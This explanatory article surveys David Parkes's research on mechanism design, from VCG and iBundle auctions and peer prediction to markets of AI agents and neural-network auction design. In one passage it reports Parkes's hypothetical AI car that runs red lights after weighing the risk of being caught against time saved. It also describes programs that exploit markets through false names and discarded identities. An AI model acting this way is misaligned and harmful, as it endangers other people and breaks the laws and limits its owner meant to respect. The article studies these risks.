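# David C. Parkes on economic reasoning, mechanism design and the risks of interacting AI agents

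## Auctions and honest reporting among self-interested agents, 2000–2016

David C. Parkes is a British-American computer scientist at Harvard University who works at the intersection of computer science and economics. He designs rules for auctions, sharing resources and collecting opinions, so that participants pursuing their own interests still produce a good result for the group. Nearly all of his research is co-authored. Parkes earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, joined the Harvard faculty in 2001 and founded EconCS, a Harvard research group on economics and computer science. He spent a sabbatical in 2022–23 at Google DeepMind in London and became dean of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) in October 2023 (Harvard Gazette, *Parkes named dean of John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences*). In 2026 the International Joint Conference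 on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gave him its John McCarthy Award for mid-career researchers, citing his "foundational contributions to the interface of AI and economics" and, in particular, his mechanisms for efficiency, fairness and the alignment of incentives among many agents (Harvard SEAS, *David C. Parkes receives John McCarthy Award*).

Most of Parkes's work from this period belongs to mechanism design, which means choosing rules so that self-interested behaviour leads to a desired result. These rules, called a mechanism, turn participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. Researchers call the participants agents, whether they are people, firms or computer programs. Choosing the rules is difficult because the designer needs information that only the agents have, such as what a landing slot is worth to an airline, and an agent may gain by lying about it.

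An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium. It is strategy-proof, a much stronger property, if honest reporting is best for each participant whatever the others do. Designers care so much about honesty because of the revelation principle, by which whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. Roughly, the designer can work out how agents would have played the original game and have the new mechanism make those moves for them, so they have no reason to misreport.

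### The VCG mechanism

In a combinatorial auction, participants can bid on packages of goods as well as single goods. Suppose a seller has two goods, A and B. Bidder 1 offers 10 for both together and nothing for either alone, bidder 2 offers 6 for A, and bidder 3 offers 7 for B. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant the loss it causes the others. Bidders 2 and 3 win because their offers total 13, more than bidder 1's 10. Without bidder 2, both goods would go to bidder 1, and the total value to the other bidders would be 10. Bidder 2's participation reduces that to 7, so bidder 2 pays 10 − 7 = 3. Bidder 3 likewise pays 10 − 6 = 4.

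Bidder 2's price does not depend on its own bid, which only determines whether it wins. It wins if it bids more than 3. Lowering its bid from 6 to 5 therefore saves nothing, and lowering it below 3 forfeits a profit of 3. Overbidding does not help either. If A were worth only 2 to bidder 2, a bid of 4 would win the good at a price of 3, for a loss of 1. Bidder 1 could win by bidding above 13, but would then pay 13 for goods worth 10 to it. In general, a bidder's profit under VCG equals the total value of the chosen outcome, counting its own true value and the others' reported values, minus an amount that its report cannot change. The mechanism maximises total reported value, so an honest report makes it maximise the bidder's profit.

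The seller, however, collects 7 for two goods for which bidder 1 offered 10, a known weakness of VCG. Bidder 1 and the seller would both do better if they privately agreed on a price of, say, 8. Strategy-proofness also does not protect against groups of bidders who coordinate. If bidders 2 and 3 agreed to bid 10 each, both would win and both would pay nothing.

The survey chapter *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes, 2006) explains the problem in terms of competitive equilibrium prices, at which every bidder is content with what it gets and the seller could not raise more from any other allocation. In the example, such prices must bring in at least 10, or bidder 1 would want to buy. VCG payments match equilibrium prices only if the buyers are substitutes, meaning that any group of bidders adds at least as much value together as the sum of what its members add individually. Bidders 2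 and 3 fail this test because together they add 13 − 10 = 3, while individually they add 3 each, for a sum of 6. Parkes noted that experiments had suggested the condition often fails in realistic settings. At the time, no one had a general-purpose combinatorial auction that maximised the seller's revenue, a problem to which he and others later applied neural networks.

### Bidding on packages: iBundle

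An auction of n goods has 2^n − 1 packages to value, which is three for two goods and more than a million for twenty. The auctioneer must then find the best combination of bids on packages that do not overlap, a problem with no known fast general method, and must solve it again with each winner removed to calculate VCG payments. Most research had focused on this step, but Parkes argued that the bidders' own work had become the key bottleneck. An airline must solve scheduling, marketing and revenue management problems to value a single package of landing slots, and an efficient sealed-bid auction requires a value for every package.

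An auction in rounds can avoid much of this. If three bidders value a single good at 10, 8 and 6, a rising price stops just above 8. The auctioneer never learns the winner's exact value, and the third bidder need not bid. Parkes (1999), in *iBundle*, described a similar auction for packages of goods, called iBundle. With Lyle Ungar, of the University of Pennsylvania, he then proved that it is optimal for a reasonable bidding strategy. Parkes and Ungar (2000), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, presented it as the first iterative combinatorial auction with this property, and reported performance gains of orders of magnitude over the generalised Vickrey auction, the only optimal design then known.

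The auction runs as follows.

1. The auctioneer posts an asking price for each package, starting at zero.
2. Each bidder names the packages it wants at those prices, on the understanding that it will receive at most one of them. Provisional winners must repeat their winning bids, but may do so at the old price.
3. The auctioneer computes the provisional allocation that brings in the most revenue. Ties go first to the allocation of the previous round.
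4. If some bidder who is still competing has won nothing, the price of every package on which a losing bidder bid goes up by a small step, ε, and a new round begins. A bidder who cannot go higher may leave a last bid one step below the asking price.
5. When every bidder still competing holds a package, the auction closes and the winners pay what they bid.

In the example above, suppose bids rise in steps of 1. Bidder 1 raises its bid for the pair, and each time it takes the lead, bidders 2 and 3 raise their bids for A and B. When those bids reach 5 each, bidder 1 can only match their total of 10, and it loses the tie. Bidders 2 and 3 win, as under VCG, but pay 5 each.

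Parkes and Ungar proved that the total value of the final allocation falls short of the best possible by at most 3ε times the number of bidders or the number of goods, whichever is smaller. With two goods and steps of one cent, the loss is at most six cents. The proof uses linear programming, where every maximisation problem has a companion minimisation problem, and two solutions, one to each problem, are both optimal exactly when they satisfy certain matching conditions. The provisional allocation is a candidate solution to the first problem, and the prices are one to the second. Each round of bidding moves the pair closer to satisfying these conditions, which are also the conditions for competitive equilibrium.

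The result assumes straightforward, or myopic best-response, bidding. In each round, every bidder asks for whatever packages would give it the most profit at current prices and ignores how its bids will affect later prices. The basic version, which posts one price list for all bidders, also requires a "safety" condition that any two packages a losing bidder bids on in the same round must have a good in common. A version with a separate price list for each bidder does not need this condition.

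A self-interested bidder would not always bid straightforwardly. In the example, if bidder 2 refuses to go above 4, bidder 3 must go to 6 to keep bidder 1 out, and bidder 2 saves 1. Straightforward bidding is an equilibrium when iBundle ends at the VCG payments, which happens under a condition somewhat stricter than buyers being substitutes. Parkes and Ungar (2002) therefore extended the design in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*. The new auction continues past the first equilibrium until the prices would also be in equilibrium with any one bidder removed, and the auctioneer then gives back a discount. In the example, the prices climb to 6 for bidder 2 and 7 for bidder 3, each gets 3 back, and they pay 3 and 4, as under VCG. Bidding straightforwardly is then a best response when the others do the same, whatever their values.

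With this repair, the winners in this small case end up revealing their full values, which the rounds were supposed to spare them. Using VCG payments also brings back VCG's low revenue. And any auction that finds the efficient allocation must also, at least implicitly, discover a set of equilibrium prices, which in the worst case takes an enormous amount of communication. The hope is that iterative auctions need less in typical cases.

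Parkes also discussed having software bid on people's behalf. A proxy agent takes partial information about a bidder's values, requests more when it needs it, and bids straightforwardly. The auction designer then doesn't have to assume that people will bid this way, because the program does, but bidders have to trust the program. In 2015 Parkes and the computer scientist Michael Wellman made the broader claim that this kind of theory may fit AIs better than people.

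### Participants who come and go

In the auctions described so far, all the bidders are present at once. Suppose a seller has one item to sell each hour. A, who values an item at 10, is there in both hours and wants only one. B, who values an item at 8, is there only in the first hour, and C, who values one at 3, only in the second. The seller could run a separate second-price auction each hour, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A would then win in the first hour and pay 8. But if A waits until the second hour to bid, B wins the first item as the only bidder, and A then beats C and pays only 3.

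Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, uses the same example with ice cream that melts if unsold, and explains why it works this way. A bidder cannot affect the price it faces in a single second-price auction, but in a sequence of them it can, by choosing which auction to enter and therefore which rivals it faces.

Applying VCG over both hours removes A's incentive to hide. The best plan gives B the first item and A the second, for a total value of 18. Without A, the others would get 8 + 3 = 11; with A, they get 8, so A pays 3. Without B, A would take the first item and C the second, for a total of 13; with B, the others get 10, so B also pays 3.

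However, the seller must dispose of the first item before C arrives. If C's value were above 8, it would have been better to serve A at once and keep the second item for C. In *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, Parkes and Singh (2003) addressed this problem by giving the seller a forecast. They modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard description of decisions under uncertainty in which each decision yields a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. Here the state consists of all reports and decisions so far, and the reward is the value that participants receive. The seller can work backwards from the last period to find the decision in each state that maximises expected total value. Each participant then pays its reported value for what it got, minus the amount by which its arrival raised the expected total.

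For example, suppose C's value is 3 or 12 with equal probability. Serving B first gives an expected total of 19, and serving A first gives 17.5, so B gets the first item. Without A the expected total would be 15.5, so A's arrival adds 3.5. If C's value is 3, A gets the second item and pays 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If C's value is 12, C gets the item and A is paid 3.5 despite receiving nothing. A's profit is 3.5 in both cases, and on average A pays 1.5, which is exactly the expected loss it causes the others.

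Parkes and Singh proved that reporting truthfully and at once is an equilibrium of this mechanism if the model is correct and the seller can stall, meaning it can put off a decision about someone who can wait. If the seller can't stall, a patient participant might do better by reporting late, which delays the decision in the same way. Their running example was a coffee house that allocates wireless channels to customers, one of whom might value any ten-minute connection in the next half hour at 50 cents.

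The equilibrium is weaker than the strategy-proofness of ordinary VCG. It holds on average, provided that everyone shares the same correct beliefs about who will arrive and that the others are honest. If others lie, the seller's forecast is wrong, its decisions are no longer optimal, and an honest participant may regret being honest. Parkes stated this explicitly in the 2007 chapter and listed as an open problem how a seller could improve its model over time without weakening the incentives for honesty.

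The other obstacle is computation, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly. Parkes, Singh and Yanovsky (2004), in *Approximately Efficient Online Mechanism Design*, turned to approximate solutions. One such method samples possible futures from the current state instead of planning for every state in advance. If its estimates are accurate enough, no participant can expect to gain more than a small amount by lying. The chapter also describes a variant for participants who learn their own values over time, with payments that give them a reason to report honestly what they have learned.

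Parkes constructed a case in which the revelation principle fails in this setting. A mechanism can require a second message in hour two, which only participants who are still present can send. If participants instead make a single report on arrival, an impatient one can pose as a patient one. The principle holds again if the mechanism also requires a "heartbeat" message, which has no content, in every period of a participant's claimed stay.

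### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Bidders in an auction have to pay for what they claim to want, but people who rate restaurants on a website or grade one another's essays in an online course have no such reason to report honestly. Often there is also no correct answer to check their reports against. Peer prediction is a way to pay people for reports that cannot be checked, by comparing them with other people's reports.

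The simplest scheme pays two graders 1 whenever they agree. Suppose half of all essays are good and half bad, and each grader, after reading an essay, judges it correctly 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of the other's. Two honest graders agree when both are right or both wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Two graders who read nothing and always say "good" agree every time, so they earn more for less work. The field struggled with this problem for years, and the danger was that people who would otherwise have been honest could learn to lie because of the payments.

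*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), by Victor Shnayder, Arpit Agarwal, Rafael Frongillo and Parkes, built on a remedy that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013. Each grader gets several essays, at least one of them in common. The designer secretly picks a shared essay as the bonus essay and a different penalty essay for each grader. Both graders earn 1 if their reports on the bonus essay agree, and lose 1 if their reports on the two penalty essays agree. Graders who always say "good" now get 1 − 1 = 0. Honest graders agree on the shared essay with probability 0.68 but on unrelated essays only half the time, so they earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If only one of the two always says "good", both get 0 on average.

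That solves the problem when there are two possible answers, but with more, simple agreement can fail again. On a scale from one to five, a grader who would give a one knows that the other grader is more likely than usual to give a one or a two, and both can earn more by agreeing to report every two as a one. Shnayder and colleagues studied 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in 17 online courses. They found that the condition for simple agreement to work held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five.

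Their own rule, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, counts two reports as matching whenever they are positively correlated, even if they differ. For each pair of answers i and j, take the probability that the two graders see i and j on the same task, minus the probability of that pair if their observations were independent:

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)

The score is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise, and as before, the score on the penalty tasks is subtracted from the score on the bonus task. In the two-answer example, Δ is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 for each matching pair and −0.09 for each mismatch. Honest graders score, on average, the sum of the positive entries, here 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and no strategy gives a higher average. A grader who ignores the essays scores, on average, the sum of a whole row or column of the table, which is always zero.

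This guarantees what the authors named informed truthfulness. No pair of strategies has a higher expected payment than honest reporting by both people, and honesty pays strictly more than any pair in which at least one person ignores what he or she observed when reporting. Honest reporting can still tie with other strategies that use what people observed. If "ape" and "monkey" are correlated with the same set of answers, a labeller who says "monkey" for both earns as much as one who tells them apart. The authors proved that no mechanism of this family that uses only the signs of the correlations can break such ties. Roughly half of the questions in the course data had no such ties.

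The guarantee also requires that tasks be indistinguishable before people observe them and that people care only about the payment. It does not cover a reviewer who wants to send customers to a friend's restaurant. The designer must know which answers are positively correlated or estimate this from the reports. Estimation provably works with enough tasks, but the bound on the number needed grows with the cube of the number of possible answers, so going from two grades to five multiplies it by about sixteen. The course data came from students who were not paid under these rules, so the data can be used to measure how grades correlate but not to test how people would respond to the mechanism.

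Later work has mostly addressed the assumptions about what the designer knows. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) still found most existing mechanisms too dependent on such knowledge. Their mechanism starts with none, estimates participants' beliefs round by round and lowers payments as the estimates improve. Honesty remains optimal with high probability, but only for participants who do not look beyond the current round.

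Shnayder and colleagues took another objection from a paper by Gao and co-authors, and it is harder to meet with better statistics. People may coordinate on a signal that the designer did not intend. Graders who judge essays by length alone will agree on a shared essay more often than on unrelated ones, perhaps more often than careful graders do, and the mechanism will reward them for it. Gao and co-authors proposed comparing a random fraction of the reports with the truth, which brings back some of the checking that peer prediction was meant to avoid.

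## Markets populated by AI agents: the Science paper and the Stanford panel, 2015–2016

The theory behind these auctions and payment rules often requires more of people than they can manage. In 2015 Parkes and Michael Wellman, of the University of Michigan, considered AI agents, which might meet these requirements more easily. Such agents are programs that perceive their situation and act towards goals, often on behalf of a person or firm. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, a review article in *Science*, Parkes and Wellman asked how to design the rules for an economy of these agents.

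Parkes and Wellman's argument starts from *homo economicus*, economists' long-standing model of a person who has consistent preferences, weighs the probabilities and picks the best action available. AI researchers try to build a program that fits the same description. Parkes and Wellman called this program *machina economicus*. They assumed only that AIs might come close enough for the description to be useful, not that a perfectly rational machine would ever exist.

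If one company wrote all the programs in a market, it could write them to cooperate, but many people, firms and governments will deploy their own, and these programs' goals may conflict. A research proposal published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI safety, starts from the same premise and concludes that so many interacting AIs will form a social system, which economics can help to understand and influence. The operator of a marketplace cannot rewrite its customers' programs, but it can decide what moves they may make and what follows from each move, which is mechanism design with AIs as the participants.

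### Why the theory may suit AIs better than people

The economist Hal Varian had argued in the 1990s that mechanism design might fit software better than human beings, and Parkes and Wellman took up the idea. They cited evidence that people misreport their preferences even in strategy-proof matching systems, which can, for example, assign students to schools without using prices. A student who prefers a popular school might rank a safer one first, for fear of wasting the top place on the list. But under a strategy-proof rule, a rejection by the popular school does not reduce the student's chance at the safer one, so ranking the safer school first gains nothing and may lose the student a place at the preferred school.

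That fear need not affect a program. Its builder can read the proof and program it to report honestly, or the program can work out that lying gains it nothing. It can also follow rules too laborious for people, so a designer of markets for AIs can use more complicated bids and more rounds.

An AI agent must first learn what its owner wants. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview published with the paper in July 2015, Parkes described an AI that helps someone buy a house. It shows the buyer two houses at a time, asks which is better, and stops once it has enough information to search the market. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers preferences from a person's everyday choices. Parkes pointed out that this assumes people choose rationally on their own behalf. A student who misranks schools out of fear could teach a program to do the same,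 and the program would then report the wrong ranking even if its own reasoning were sound.

### A mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Even programs that serve their owners perfectly can produce a bad result together. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Parkes and Wellman's version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 0. A player gets more by defecting whether the other cooperates (6 instead of 4) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two rational players both defect and get 1 each.

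Parkes and Wellman showed how changing the rules can alter this. Each player may now let a mediator, also a program, play on its behalf. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects for that player. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of choices.

| This player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
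| Cooperate | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Use the mediator | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Using the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 3 when the other player also uses it. It always beats cooperating directly. Using the mediator is therefore a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that no other choice ever does better and each alternative sometimes does worse. When both players use it, they get 4 each, and neither can gain by switching. The mediator needs no money or power to punish. It only has to cooperate on a player's behalf if, and only if, the other player has also signed up, a condition that neither player could impose alone.

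Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, though. If the other player defects directly, a player gets 1 with or without the mediator and so gains nothing by switching. A player who thinks there is any chance that the other will use the mediator should use it too. But a program that learns by trial and error among defectors would get 1 either way, so it would have no reason from experience to choose the mediator.

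Whether a mediator is desirable also depends on how it affects people outside the game, while the example assumes that cooperation is good for everyone. If the players are two shops and "cooperating" means keeping prices high, the mediator supports a cartel at their customers' expense.

### Search advertising

The clearest real example in Parkes and Wellman's article is the auction for advertising space beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and higher bidders get higher positions on the page. The early auctions used a first-price rule, under which each advertiser paid its own bid. Advertisers soon used robots that tried to bid just enough to hold a position.

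Suppose, for example, that the top position brings 100 clicks a day and the second brings 50. The minimum bid is $1, and a click is worth $10 to advertiser A and $8 to advertiser B. Their robots outbid each other for the top position in steps of ten cents. At about $4.50, B would make $350 a day at the top, the same as in second position at the $1 minimum, so its robot drops to $1. A's robot then cuts its bid to $1.10, which is enough to keep the top position. B's robot offers $1.20, and the bids start rising again. Plotted over time, they form a sawtooth pattern. Parkes said in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* that the constant adjustments overloaded the search engines' systems.

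The search engines changed to a second-price rule, under which an advertiser pays the next-highest bid. If A bids $10 and B bids $4.50, A pays $4.50 per click. A would save nothing by cutting its bid to $5, and B would have to pay $10 per click to take the top position, so neither needs to change its bid.

With more than one position for sale, this rule is not strategy-proof. If B bid its full value of $8, A would make $200 a day in the top position by bidding honestly, but could make $450 by dropping to second position and paying $1 per click. Parkes was suitably modest in the magazine, claiming only that second prices made it "less useful" to speculate about rivals' bids and that the cycles stabilised.

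Advertisers no longer needed robots to guard a position under the new rule, but they then turned to programs with broader goals, such as maximizing profit within a budget. The search engines built that function into their own systems too, so an advertiser now states its budget and goals, and the search engine's proxy bidder works out the bids. Parkes and Wellman see this as an example of the revelation principle, since the mechanism now makes the moves that advertisers' own robots used to make. Parkes told Harvard SEAS that human societies have few mechanisms like this, but that they may become more common among AIs.

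The principle assumes that the mechanism does what its operator promises. A search engine earns more when advertisers pay more, so an advertiser that hands over its budget and goals must trust the proxy not to use that information against it. Bidders had to trust Parkes's earlier proxy agents in the same way, but their designer was trying to find the efficient allocation, whereas a search engine also considers revenue.

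### False names and disposable identities

Unlike a person, who usually has one name and one reputation, a program can operate under many identities and easily drop any of them. Parkes and Wellman discussed three ways to exploit this freedom or the reputation systems meant to limit it.

One is false-name bidding, in which a single bidder poses as several. Suppose that in the earlier VCG auction with two goods, bidder 1 offers 10 for the pair and the only rival values the pair at 8. The rival loses if it bids honestly. If it instead enters under two names and bids 10 for each good, both names win. Removing either name would leave the value the others obtain unchanged at 10, so each name pays nothing. In the earlier example two bidders had to agree on this trick, but here one program does it alone. The proof that VCG is strategy-proof assumes that each bidder has only one identity.

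Reputation systems work less well when sellers can discard their identities. A good record gives a seller a reason not to cheat only if the seller can't escape a bad one by changing its name. Suppose an honest sale earns 2 and a fraudulent one earns 5. If buyers treat newcomers as well as established sellers, a program can earn 5 every time by cheating and returning under a new name. The operator can start newcomers with a poor reputation, so that a program that changes its name faces several sales on poor terms, but honest newcomers face the same penalty. The operator can also tie each program to a verified owner, with some loss of privacy.

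The third problem is strategic feedback. Reputation systems depend on participants' reports about one another, and a program may underrate a competitor or trade praise with an ally. Peer prediction offers little protection, because its guarantee applies to raters who care only about the payment.

### Objections to machina economicus

Parkes and Wellman raised several objections themselves. The most obvious is that AIs are not fully rational either. Parkes stressed in both interviews that they would fall short because some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally in the time available. He gave the example of poker. Researchers had recently produced a program that essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, but it had taken decades and covered only a restricted two-player game. His answer was that the theory can be useful without being exact, and that machina economicus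 may need its own economic theories because it may deviate from rationality in different ways from people.

A second objection is that agents may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. They may lack the information or computing power to find it, or there may be several equilibria, as in the mediated Prisoner's Dilemma. The designer can help by choosing a strategy-proof rule, under which an agent does not have to predict what the others will do. Parkes said the aim of changing the rules was to "try to actually simplify the reasoning". In the first-price advertising auctions, which were not strategy-proof, the robots responded sensibly to one another, but their bids kept cycling.

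The other two objections concern the designer's freedom. The first is that hardly anyone gets to design a market from scratch, since its rules have usually grown up over time and its participants are used to them. The search engines show that an operator can still improve a market while it is running, although they had unusual control over theirs. The second is that property, contract and liability law governs what agents can do in every market, and no single operator can rewrite it. Legislators and courts are therefore designers too, though they work more slowly and have many other purposes to serve.

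Parkes and Wellman left open, as empirical questions, how closely AIs would approach rationality and whether groups of them would behave as equilibrium theory predicts. Researchers later began to test these questions with language models. The central claim is that if AIs come close enough to rationality, economists' theories of design "may prove more relevant" to them than to people.

In *Machina-economicus or homo-complexicus* (2020), the American policy scholar Gregory Daneke made a harsher criticism, arguing that mainstream economics could use AI to revive its discredited picture of human beings. Daneke favours complexity economics, which treats an economy as a constantly changing system that is seldom in equilibrium. He was criticising mainstream economics in general, and much of what he said does not apply to Parkes and Wellman, who proposed rules for machines and did not claim that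 people are rational. The point about equilibrium is a more serious objection to their work. If a mechanism produces good results only in equilibrium, there is little assurance that it will produce them in a market where programs keep learning and new ones keep arriving.

### Unintended consequences, liability and the "right" outcome

In the interviews, Parkes was more concerned about what happens when an AI pursues its goal too well. He told Harvard SEAS that an AI car instructed to get into the city as quickly as possible might run some red lights after weighing the chance of being caught against the time saved. The car would be reasoning correctly, but its owner left the law and other people's safety out of the goal, and making the car more rational would not add them.

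He saw a similar tension in the stock market, where fast trading algorithms had raised concerns about fairness and efficiency, but AI could also make markets more efficient by matching supply and demand better. According to Harvard Magazine, algorithms drove more than 70 percent of US stock-market trades.

The magazine added an example to Parkes's remark that designers sometimes fail to anticipate how their programs will interact. In 2011 a price war between robots raised the Amazon listing for an out-of-print biology book about flies to $23 million. Very simple rules can have this effect. If one seller's program always charges 1% less than a rival's, and the rival's always charges 25% more than the first, both prices rise by almost 24% in each round. A $50 book would pass $23 million after about sixty rounds. Neither rule is absurd by itself, and a price cap in either program would have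 stopped the climb.

Parkes also asked who would be liable if someone's agent made a transaction that led to a death through a chain of events that was very hard to foresee. The magazine gave the example of a program that buys up a drug for possible profit and so deprives a patient who urgently needs it. The owner would not have intended the harm, and the programmer could hardly have predicted it. Parkes thought new laws might be necessary.

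Finally, he asked how anyone could verify that a system will *always* do the right thing, and who decides what is right. Should the outcome be fair, should it maximise welfare, should it respect laws? Mechanism design cannot settle this, because the designer must choose an objective before looking for rules that achieve it. For example, VCG maximises total value regardless of who receives it. Parkes said that society would have to agree on the answer. Two years later, in the keynote abstract *On AI, Markets and Machine Learning*, Parkes (2017) wrote that an "agent-mediated economy" had nearly arrived and held much promise, provided that AIs represent people's preferences and that system designs capture society's values.

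### The Stanford panel of 2016

In the meantime Parkes had joined a much broader assessment of AI, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The project began in December 2014 and convenes a new panel roughly every five years. Its first report was *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016). Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel that wrote it, which included Parkes.

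The panel relied on expert discussion and ran no experiments or formal forecasts. Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that its members chose their topics in online brainstorming sessions, drafted the sections in one day in February 2016 and then revised them. They examined eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport and healthcare to work and entertainment, covering the previous 15 years and the next 15 in each. They left out military uses and deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or pessimistic. Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the tight schedule had made the panel less diverse in geography and discipline than it should have been.

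The AI100 report discusses the economy mostly in terms of labour. In the chapter *Employment and Workplace*, the panel expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, and to create new jobs that are harder to imagine than the ones at risk. It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation. Cheaper goods would in effect make everyone richer. In the long run, however, many citizens' labour might no longer pay for an acceptable standard of living, while the gains went to a small group at the top. The panel called for a political response, possibly including a guaranteed basic income.

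Parkes's own field is less prominent in the report. The chapter on work mentions AI research on creating new markets and making existing ones more efficient, and the report lists algorithmic game theory, the study of strategic behaviour using computer science, among its active research areas. The main messages that Grosz and Stone selected from the report do not include the risk, prominent in the Science article, that AIs with different owners might together produce bad results.

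The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that no one had developed machines with long-term goals and intent of their own, or was likely to do so in the near future. This was a group judgement and does not show how Parkes himself weighed the question. Dafoe and Russell (2016) disputed it that November in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. By 2026, AI100's own third report had concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

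## Machine learning as a designer of auctions, taxes and collective choices, 2017–2025

Mechanism designers usually try to prove that the rules they propose are the best possible, but for many problems nobody has found such a proof. From 2017, Parkes and several groups of co-authors instead had computers search for good rules. They used neural networks, mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a program tunes until the output scores well on a chosen measure.

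They began with auctions that maximise the seller's revenue. Roger Myerson solved this problem for a single item in 1981. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A second-price auction earns 1/3 on average. If the seller sets a minimum price of 1/2, it loses the sale a quarter of the time, when both values are below 1/2, but it collects 1/2 instead of the lower bidder's value when only one value is above 1/2. Average revenue rises to 5/12, the most any incentive-compatible auction can earn here. There is no general solution for two or more items, even with only two bidders and two items. VCG does not help, because it maximises total value, not revenue.

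Earlier computer methods listed every possible combination of values on a grid and solved for the best rules with linear programming. As Curry, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey Parkes co-wrote, the grid soon grows too large to handle. Three bidders with ten possible values for each of ten items already give 10^30 combinations.

### Learning an auction

In *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2021) summarised work they had first posted with Parkes in 2017. Their main design, RegretNet, uses two networks. The allocation network takes everyone's bids and gives each bidder a probability of receiving each item. Its structure keeps the probabilities for any item from adding up to more than 1. The payment network sets each bidder's payment as a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the value it reported for what it gets. An honest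 bidder therefore never expects to pay more than the value of what it gets.

Nothing in this structure makes honesty worthwhile. If the program simply maximised revenue on honest bids, it would learn to charge every winner its full bid, and real bidders would respond by bidding less. Dütting and colleagues therefore measured regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting its value. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and its only rival bids 4. Under a first-price rule, an honest bid of 10 wins and leaves no profit, while a bid just above 4 leaves a profit of almost 6, so regret is about 6. Under a second-price rule the bidder pays 4 whatever winning bid it makes, and regret is 0. In general, bidder i's regret is

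regretᵢ = E[ max over v′ of uᵢ(v′, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ]

where uᵢ is the bidder's profit at its true value vᵢ, v′ is any report it might make instead, v₋ᵢ stands for the other bidders' values, and E is the average over all values that might occur. If regret is zero for every bidder, the auction is strategy-proof, except perhaps for cases with probability zero.

Training used 640,000 sampled sets of values, in small batches. For each batch, the program held the auction fixed and searched for each bidder's most profitable false bid, adjusting it 25 times in whichever direction raised that bidder's profit. It then adjusted both networks to increase revenue and reduce regret. The weight on regret kept rising while any regret remained, so an auction could not keep scoring well by taking money from bidders who would have done better to lie.

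The first row of the table compares the result with a proved optimum. The optimum is unknown for the other two rows, so they compare the results with selling each item separately by Myerson's method. A bidder's value for each item lies between 0 and 1, and its value for several items is the sum of its values for each.

| Setting | RegretNet's revenue | Average regret | Revenue of the comparison |
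|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | 0.554 | below 0.001 | 0.550 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.541 | below 0.002 | 5.310 |
| 5 bidders, 10 items | 6.778 | below 0.005 | 6.716 |

No strategy-proof auction can earn more than the optimum in the first row, so RegretNet's extra 0.004 must come from bidders' small remaining incentive to lie or from chance in the 10,000 test cases. In the other settings, RegretNet earned about 4% and 1% more than selling the items separately.

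For a single bidder, Dütting and colleagues also used an exact method, RochetNet, which learns a menu of offers with prices. The bidder gets whichever offer best suits its report, and since the report cannot change the menu, the bidder gains nothing by lying. In the two-item case, the best menu charges 2/3 for either item and about 0.86 for both. RochetNet matched the optimal revenue of 0.550 after about ten minutes of training, compared with 11 hours for RegretNet.

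RochetNet also proved useful to theorists. Other researchers had proposed an auction for one bidder and any number of items, and proved it optimal for up to six. RochetNet found almost the same rules for up to ten. When the bidder's values for two items were correlated, Dütting and colleagues saw a pattern in the learned menus, guessed the general solution and then proved it. For some distributions, the best menu includes a lottery that gives the buyer one item for certain and the other with some probability.

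### Making honesty exact

RegretNet's main weakness is that it makes honest bidding only approximately optimal. An average regret of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain a thousandth by lying, or that one bidder in 500 can gain 0.5. The test might also miss the best lie, since it searches step by step from random starting points. Curry and colleagues warned that even a small incentive to lie may change bidding substantially. Such a change could easily erase a 1% revenue advantage.

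One remedy is to search only among affine maximisers, which are versions of VCG that give extra weight to some bidders or outcomes. These auctions are always strategy-proof, but the best auction may not be among them. *GemNet* (2024), by Tonghan Wang, Yanchen Jiang and Parkes, removed this restriction by extending RochetNet's menus to several bidders.

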